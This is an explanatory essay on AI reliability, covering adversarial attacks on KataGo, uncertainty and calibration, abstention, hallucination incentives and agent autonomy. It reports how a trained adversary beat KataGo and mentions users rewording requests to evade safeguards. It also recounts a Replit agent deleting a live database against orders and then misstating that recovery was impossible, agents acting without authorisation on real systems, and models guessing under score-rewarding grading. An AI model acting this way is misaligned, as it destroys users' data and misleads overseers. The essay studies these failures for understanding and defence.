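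The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

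These games are a borderline case of fragility, because the adversary steers play into strange positions rather than slightly altering a normal one. The change is still small by the human standard, since amateurs easily handle the same positions.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning against versions that searched even a little. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 search steps, with a variant of the same strategy.

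Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was extra training on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had run for more than a year. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo then trained against them. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. With 65,536 search steps per move, the first program lost 56% of its games to newly trained adversaries, the second lost 42% and the third lost 78%.

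The nine rounds of defence did make KataGo much harder to beat when it searched deeply, and each defence took little computing compared with the attack it answered. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096. However, the programs failed to learn the general idea of a ring, which people pick up quickly. They learned to handle the rings they had met, but could still lose to a ring of a different shape or with different stones inside.

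Later work on smaller systems fits this pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Training the network against the attack cut the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a retrained attacker found a new weak spot. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves. In one family of poker games, removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. As in the linear example, random disturbances understate the worst case, and the gap grows with the size of the system.

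### Robust accuracy and the needs of engineering

Researchers have measured progress most carefully on images. The standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Among the specially trained models in *VanillaBench* (2026), accuracy ranges from 82% to 94% on unaltered images and from 27% to 64% under attack. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, accuracy under attack is between 26% and 64% for changes of up to 4.

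Better results exist. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model with 66.1% accuracy under attack, and an older leaderboard reproduced by Nicholas Carlini lists a 2023 model with 71.07%. The 2023 model classified 93.27% of the unchanged photographs correctly, so small changes lowered its accuracy by 22 points. Even these figures may be too high, because the tests count only the failures that their attacks find. Robustness to one type of change also may not carry over to another. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across different ways of measuring a change's size.

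Jin and colleagues describe a "robustness gap" between what safety-critical systems require and what neural networks deliver. They note that 95% accuracy is excellent in ordinary applications, while aviation and driving often require more than 99.9999%. Over a million decisions, 95% accuracy means 50,000 errors and 99.9999% means one. The comparison is rough, since they don't say whether the higher figure applies to each decision, each hour or each journey.

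They describe five other differences between engineering systems and ordinary applications. Engineering systems face disturbances that are hard to model, such as worn parts, ageing sensors and dropped camera frames. Their outputs must obey physical laws, and their failures can kill people. They need formal verification before use, whereas ordinary applications are only checked on a test set. They also sometimes need to stop operating. A driverless car in a storm beyond its abilities should park somewhere safe, even if a more robust vision model might have kept it going a little longer. Most theory deals with small numerical changes to the input. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) adds that slight differences between training and use arise normally in physical systems, without any attacker, because of sensor noise, manufacturing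 tolerances and recalibration.

### Rewording a request

A common small change to a language model's input is a different wording of the same request, and average accuracy can hide its effect. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions in five wordings each, and the model gets 80 right in each wording. If it gets the same 80 right every time, wording makes no difference. If success on each wording is independent, the model gets only about 33% of the questions right in all five (0.8⁵). Average accuracy is 80% in both cases, but in the second, whether the model answers correctly often depends on how the user phrases the question.

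The tester also has to repeat each wording several times, because a model can answer the same request differently from run to run. Researchers at Princeton have run paraphrase tests on current systems.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and fail to react when a change in wording alters the meaning. Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned agent apparently did this when a familiar tool's description changed. Training a model to ignore changes in wording could make this problem worse. Some people reword requests to get around a model's safeguards, and Jin and Lee note that new ways of doing so often appear within days of an update.

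### Whether robustness costs accuracy, and whether scale helps

Training against attacks means choosing parameters that minimise the worst error within the allowed change, averaged over all training cases. Many researchers report that this lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls the loss a common trade-off. In *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 models scored 4.8 to 7.8 points lower on unchanged images than ordinary models of the same design. Jin and colleagues cite proofs that, in some simple settings, no model can be both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate.

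The trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't universal. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced their network's error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Some robust models in *VanillaBench* match ordinary ones when the test limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it has no such fundamental trade-off, but their defences still failed. Loss of accuracy therefore can't fully explain why robustness is hard to achieve.

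Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from using a more robust rule also comes from the choice of test set. In the workshop example, replacing the bench rule with the crack rule lowers accuracy on the old photographs from 95% to 90%. If a share r of future photographs comes from the repainted workshop, the bench rule's accuracy is 95 − 45r per cent, which falls below 90% once r exceeds one ninth. Whether the more robust rule is worth using depends on how often the disturbance will occur, and a test set that never contains the disturbance shows only the rule's disadvantage.

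Researchers also disagree about whether larger models will cure fragility. Large-scale training seems to have made models more robust to many shifts in their data, as the paper on monitoring Gemini reported. But Jin and colleagues cite work in which gains in adversarial robustness slowed sharply beyond a certain model size. They also cite a proof that, for some problems, the conflict between robustness and accuracy goes away only if the network grows exponentially with the number of inputs. More computing at the time of use helped KataGo only modestly. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 steps to 10 million, reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. These results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to a trick that amateurs can see, though none of them directly measures the largest language models of 2026.

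### Learning from failures one can afford

If no defence holds for long, perhaps systems should improve with every attack. Jin and Lee argue that AI safety should aim for this property, called antifragility. Their case, like the numbered argument, rests partly on changing environments and the limits of testing before release. They add that systems that never face new challenges can lose the ability to handle them. They want controlled exposure to rare events, continuous monitoring and safe stress tests to become standard practice during deployment.

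Jin and Lee support this with a model in which an agent picks the plan that looks best in its own picture of the world. Suppose the chosen plan looks worth 100 but is really worth 20, while the truly best plan looks worth at least 90 and the agent misjudges its value by at most 5. The best plan is then really worth at least 85, so the agent loses at least 65. Jin and Lee conclude that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems, but their theorem shows only that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted picture that leads to disaster. It does not establish that every real system has such a picture.

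The main objection to the proposal is that some failures are too harmful to allow for the sake of learning. A hospital or an airline can't let a system make fatal mistakes so that its successor will improve. Jin and Lee accept this and propose keeping the usual safeguards while looking for recoverable failures in simulations and small trials. But simulations contain only the disturbances somebody thought to include, a limit that Zhou pointed out. Mujumdar and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that their system always has a reset action that returns it to a safe point.

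Go is close to the ideal case for antifragility. A lost game does almost no harm, the rules never change, and KataGo's developers could add each new attack to its training. This training made later attacks harder to develop and less successful, as Jin and Lee would predict, but after more than a year of it, a new adversary still won more than half its games against KataGo.

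## Uncertainty: what the system and its operators do not know

A fragile system would be easier to manage if its operators could tell which outputs were likely to be wrong. The fourth premise of the numbered argument was that they often can't. How far this holds depends on the kind of uncertainty. People use the word for several things, and a method that measures one can miss the others.

Suppose three technicians use the maintenance assistant. The first asks how long a new bearing will last. Nobody could give an exact answer, because bearings of the same make fail at different ages by chance. The second asks about an aircraft type that was missing from both the training data and the stored manuals. An exact answer exists, but the model has learned nothing that would lead to it. The third asks the same question twice and gets two different part numbers because of the way the software produces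 text.

One kind of uncertainty can occur without the others. A model with a gap in its training may give the same wrong answer every time, so a technician who repeats the question as a check would be wrongly reassured.

### Chance, ignorance and the line between them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that estimate for lack of data.

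Failure records show the same difference. If 5 of 10 bearings failed within a year, the estimated failure rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If 500 of 1,000 failed, the estimate is still 50%, but the standard error is 1.6 points. The extra records remove most of the epistemic uncertainty about the rate, but they don't help a mechanic predict whether a particular bearing will fail. The chance is still about 50%, so the airline has to keep spares.

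Several critics object that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict even a coin toss to some degree. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world."

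Suppose half the bearings work in wet climates, where 90% fail within a year, and half in dry climates, where 10% fail. A model without data on climate gives every bearing a 50% chance of failure, and the variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once the airline records the climate, the variance within each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So 64% of the variance that looked like chance was due to missing information. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a richer model explains some of what looked like noise.

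The distinction is still useful if the operator reads it narrowly. "Aleatoric" then means that more of the same records won't reduce the uncertainty, but a new sensor might. In a conversation, the missing information is often what the user meant, and the system can ask.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Both kinds of uncertainty are usually measured on the assumption that the model has the right variables and the right list of possible answers. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, used "known unknowns" for uncertain things that a system can reason about explicitly and "unknown unknowns" for things that its models leave out.

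In Zhou's forest, a tree may have one of five familiar diseases. Which one it has is a known unknown, and the model spreads its probability over the five. A disease that arrives with a new insect is an unknown unknown. The five probabilities still add up to 100%, so the model may give 95% to a disease the tree doesn't have. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the term "ontological" uncertainty for this kind of doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate.

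Dietterich gives two reasons why engineers can't solve the problem by building a complete model. The first is that nobody can list every precondition or consequence of an action. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts before it will start, but it also needs to have no potato in its tail pipe. The second is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. The error rate is roughly proportional to the model's complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous training set.

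Engineers have better tools for known unknowns. For example, a planning program can choose the plan with the best average over its worst 10% of outcomes, instead of the best average overall. In Dietterich's illustration, this raises the average of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up some very good outcomes. He also reports a proof that such a plan protects against errors in the program's probabilities, provided that the errors change the probability of any course of events by a factor of less than ten. This protection doesn't cover events that the program left out, because their probability in the program is zero and multiplying it by ten doesn't change it.

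### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, the same request sometimes produces different answers, although they should be identical.

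Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

Rounding errors vary from run to run only if the order of the additions changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, to explain why the order changes. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

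The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In tests of four small models, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that token probabilities fluctuated about 5 to 11 times as much with the BF16 number format as with FP16, which keeps more digits.

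One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, because the model calculates every later token from the ones before it. If one token in 1,000 changes, an answer of 500 tokens has about a 39% chance of containing at least one change. In an agent, the changed token could be the name of a tool. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), special software can make outputs identical from run to run, but doing so has drawbacks.

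Identical outputs make tests easier to repeat, but they can still be wrong, and variation can be a useful warning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. When they asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the right answer is 1. Comparing the three dates would have revealed the problem, but two of the letter counts could have matched even though both were wrong.

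### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, and an operator can compare these scores with which answers were right. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

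One measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the system above with two others.

| System | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence (70 of 100 right) and 60% confidence (60 of 100 right) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
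| Always 75% confidence, 75% of answers right | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% confidence on right answers, 98% on wrong ones, half of answers right | 0.495 | 1 |

The system that scores every answer at 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong. An operator could catch every error from the last system by rejecting answers that score below 98.5%, even though that system is badly calibrated. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than uninformative scores. With enough labelled cases, the operator could learn that the last system's answers are wrong when they score 98%, and replace that score. No such adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all score 75%.

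Calibration error can also be low because overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others. If the maintenance assistant always states 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time on one aircraft type and 65% on another, its ECE is zero when technicians ask about the two types equally often.

Later stages of training seem to make language models more overconfident. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI charts reproduced by Kalai and colleagues. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive versions of four small open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences between answers than after the earlier training on worked examples.

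The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be much larger on hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, and found calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and its calibration error was 0.84. These results are weak evidence about ordinary requests, but they show that a model's stated confidence can stay high on questions that are too hard for it.

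### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set includes the right one. This guarantee does not depend on the model's calibration. A common version has four steps.

1. The developer sets aside labelled cases that played no part in training, say 99 photographs of aircraft parts. She also chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10%.
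2. She gives each photograph a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. In general, with n cases and an error rate of α, she takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, she scores every possible answer in the same way and keeps all those at or below the cutoff.

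If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For a photograph that the model rates as 70% crack, 20% corrosion and 10% scratch, the set contains crack and corrosion.

The coverage guarantee is that the set has at least a 90% chance of including the right answer. It holds because the score of the new photograph's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a ranking with the other 99 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model tends to produce large sets of little use.

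The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the distribution has shifted, the new case may be more likely to have a high score, and the proof no longer supports the 90% figure.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of cases are routine, with 95% coverage, and 10% are unusual, with 45% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, the guaranteed level. If unusual cases rise to 40% of the total, coverage falls to 75%, and the procedure itself does not detect the drop.

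An operator who can estimate the shift may be able to restore the guarantee by weighting the old cases, as in the correction for covariate shift. Weighting can't help with a new class. If the model's list contains five diseases and a tree has a sixth, no set drawn from the list can include the right answer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data before trusting the model's answer. Dietterich's team at Oregon State University needed such a check for a program that identified stream insects from photographs. They had trained it on 54 groups of insects, and it did well on a separate test set. But real samples from streams also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The program assigned every image to one of its 54 groups, so it would have classified a twig as an insect.

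The researchers hoped the program would have low confidence on unfamiliar objects, so they tried rejecting every object below a confidence threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the program rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

As with the screening test, the consequences depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and both error rates are 20%. The check catches 80 of the 100 but also rejects 1,980 familiar images, so only about 4% of the rejected images are unfamiliar. An operator who had to review every rejected image might soon stop doing so.

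Dietterich's group also tried a separate anomaly detector, which measures how far an input is from the training examples and rejects it if that distance exceeds a chosen threshold. They trained one on images of the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet. It did better than a check based on conformal prediction, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters. These results are from 2017, and current detectors may well do better, but lowering the threshold to catch more new inputs still means rejecting more familiar ones.

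Detecting a shift is easier if the operator can wait. She can compare the distribution of the latest 500 inputs, for instance, with that of the 500 before them. This may reveal a gradual shift that no single input would show, but it comes too late for the first few hundred cases. It also can't detect a concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

How unfamiliar an input looks is an imperfect guide to whether a model will get it wrong. A model may classify a snowy photograph correctly even if such photographs are new to it. A model may also not know a little-known person's birthday, but the question looks just like one about Einstein's, so a detector that examines only the question is likely to miss that the model doesn't know the answer.

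### When to abstain

A system with a usable confidence score can decline to answer when the score is too low. The right cutoff depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only when p > c/(1 + c).

The system should answer when its confidence is above 50% if the penalty for an error is 1 point, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits this rule to Chow, who published work on it in 1970. If abstaining also has a penalty, perhaps because an aircraft has to wait on the ground, the cutoff falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for an error and a is the penalty for abstaining. With c = 3 and a = 1, the cutoff is 50% instead of 75%.

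The rule works only if p is accurate. The system in the calibration example assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time. If an error deducts 3 points, the system will answer, because 90% is above the 75% cutoff. It will average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per answer, which is worse than abstaining.

### The argument that grading rewards guessing

With c = 0, the cutoff is also 0, so always guessing gives a system its highest expected score. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why language models still hallucinate after years of work on the problem. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they published the 2025 paper.

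Their argument begins with pretraining. They show that any language model also works as a classifier of true and false statements, if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's errors as a writer then have a lower limit that depends on its errors as a classifier:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities for text depart from calibration. For an unknown person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. The classifier can do little better than guess, so err_iiv is near ½ and err is near 1.

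A pretrained model would still get some facts wrong even if all its training data were true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Alan Turing first proposed using the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while another gets the same 60 right, guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 of those right. The model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60. If 3 points were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −44, and the model that abstains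 would still score 60.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore proposes that existing benchmarks penalise errors and state the penalty in each question. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies between users and tasks. Stating the penalty at least makes clear what the model should do.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature*, added an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With this check, Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%, but its share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. The check therefore lowers the model's score in a ranking by accuracy, but raises it from 43 to 52 when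 each error carries a 1-point penalty.

When the questions stated the penalty, the models abstained more as it increased. Without the consistency check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question.

### Replies and later tests

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading can't solve the problem because a language model has no way to detect that its answer lacks a basis. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model learns to produce in certain contexts. The *Nature* experiment is evidence against the strong form of this claim. Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 72% of the questions it answered without the check and 87% with it, so agreement between its answers helped predict whether they were right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites earlier findings that larger models can evaluate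 their own answers to some extent.

The same paper reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, where hallucination means a mismatch with the truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes such claims, arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. The two positions seem compatible, since a model that declines to answer fails to match the truth but doesn't state a falsehood.

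*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more limited criticism that the 2025 argument includes both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination, without an experiment to separate them. The argument shows that guessing raises scores under the usual grading, but not how much of the guessing would stop if the grading changed.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models adapt when told the penalty for a wrong answer. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference. The researchers then applied the cutoff themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties, but all still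 scored below zero, which they would have earned by always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high.

These results conflict with the *Nature* experiment, in which models abstained more at higher penalties. The questions, models and wording all differed, and Moon's tests suggest that wording matters a lot. He added a line telling small open models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With a stated cutoff of 75%, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But when he kept the line and raised the cutoff from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the higher abstention rate could have concluded that the models were following the cutoff.

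Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the cutoff. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the cutoff. Knowing their own accuracy better would not have fixed this. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, as the *Nature* results suggest.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists some newer benchmarks that already treat abstentions separately, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty for errors in real requests. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) took this into account when it scored commercial products that answer from stored documents. It deducted 4 points for each error without stating the penalty to the products, so the scores reflected how readily they abstained by default.

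An operator can also set the cutoff outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, and correct the confidence scores first. Moon used labelled answers to make the correction. When the labels came from the same questions he used for the test, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a cutoff of 50%. When he fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a cutoff of 75%. An operator who wants a reliable cutoff therefore needs labelled cases from her own users, and new ones when their questions change.

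## Autonomy: errors that take effect before anyone checks

An operator who can't tell which outputs are wrong can still have a person check them before they take effect. The fifth premise of the numbered argument was that autonomy removes this safeguard. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that the software around a model can include approval checkpoints, which limit an agent's autonomy.

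### Who reviews an output

Autonomy is a property of the deployment, and the operator sets it through permissions and approval rules. An airline could have the maintenance assistant suggest a part for a technician to order, or prepare an order that waits for her approval. The assistant could also place the order after an hour unless she cancels it, or place it immediately and log it. The model and its error rate could be the same in all four cases.

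Autonomy is also separate from capability. A model that solves difficult math problems for a student to check has almost no autonomy, while a mediocre model that can issue refunds has a lot.

A script that follows a fixed rule, such as deleting log files after 30 days, acts without anyone approving each deletion. But the engineer who wrote the rule reviewed it then, and she can work out from it which files the script will delete. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* describes agentic systems as pursuing a goal without pre-defined behavioural scripts. When such a system acts unattended, nobody has approved the action, either as a rule beforehand or as a proposal at the time.

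Removing the review sometimes makes sense. The same work describes a hypothetical agent that watches for leaks while a crew handles liquid hydrogen. If it detects one, it alerts an operator and starts the ventilation without waiting for approval. Waiting could let the gas build up, and ventilating unnecessarily does little harm. When an agent deletes data, however, a mistaken deletion usually does more harm than waiting for approval.

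### The same error rate with and without review

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without his permission. The agent then produced a message stating that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

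A coding assistant that only suggests commands could make mistakes as often as an agent that runs them, but fewer would take effect if an engineer checked them first. Suppose a model writes 1,000 database commands, and ten of them (1%) would do damage. If an engineer reads each command before running it and catches eight of the bad ones, two take effect. If the agent runs the commands itself, all ten do. Without waiting for review, the agent might also run 10,000 commands in the same time, and 100 bad ones would take effect.

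Agents are doing more work at some companies. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents at OpenAI went from doing 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. People can't read every command at that rate, which limits any plan that depends on human oversight.

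Lemkin's instruction was text in the model's input, which a model can fail to follow. Database permissions would have blocked the command whatever the model wrote.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under evaluation had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' real systems. Pan and colleagues note that ordinary safeguards were reduced or disabled in such evaluations, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often agents do this in normal use.

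### Errors over many steps

Agents also need more steps to go right than assistants do. If a task has n essential steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

If the agent, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and all 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study from the research institute METR, similarly attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

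Repair works only if someone can still undo the error. If 10 of the 100 steps, such as sending a payment, are irreversible and the checker looks at each step only afterwards, the success rate is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰ = 83%. A person who reviewed only those 10 steps in advance and caught nine in ten of their errors would bring it back to 90%. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit of advance review without reviewing every step in advance.

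The assumption of independence matters more for the 90% figure than for the 37% figure. Without repair, a run fails at its first error, so later errors don't change the outcome. But when errors can be repaired, an early one can mislead later checks. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, warn that a small misinterpretation early in a long task can grow without the user noticing. For example, if the maintenance assistant mistakes the aircraft type in step 3, a check in step 20 that relies on the recorded type will approve the wrong part.

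### Testing the constant failure rate

The same reasoning applies to tasks measured by time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human expert would need to do the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

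METR's measurements can be used to test this idea. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a curve fitted to its results gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% chance. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This equals 0.8 when t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

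METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks to estimate the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model succeeds at a given rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, the horizon is at least 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% success. If the model's failure rate were constant over the length of a task, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours 9 minutes, well above the measured value.

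Ord had already changed his mind by then, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Ord now thinks failure rates fall as a task goes on, so agents do worse than his first model suggested on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones. Hamilton used the curve exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale, k = 1 means a constant failure rate and k below 1 means a falling one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Hamilton's estimates of k as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The Mythos figures give a k of 0.69 if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, and a lower k if the horizon is longer.

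Zhao argues that such curves can't show what happens within a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it never changes within any task. This happens because the agent tends to fail sooner at hard tasks, so easy ones make up a growing share of the tasks still going well.

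Zhao also provides a quick check for the type of curve METR fits. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how the tasks differ in difficulty. Mythos's ratio is below a quarter. Its figures count against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes safer the longer it works.

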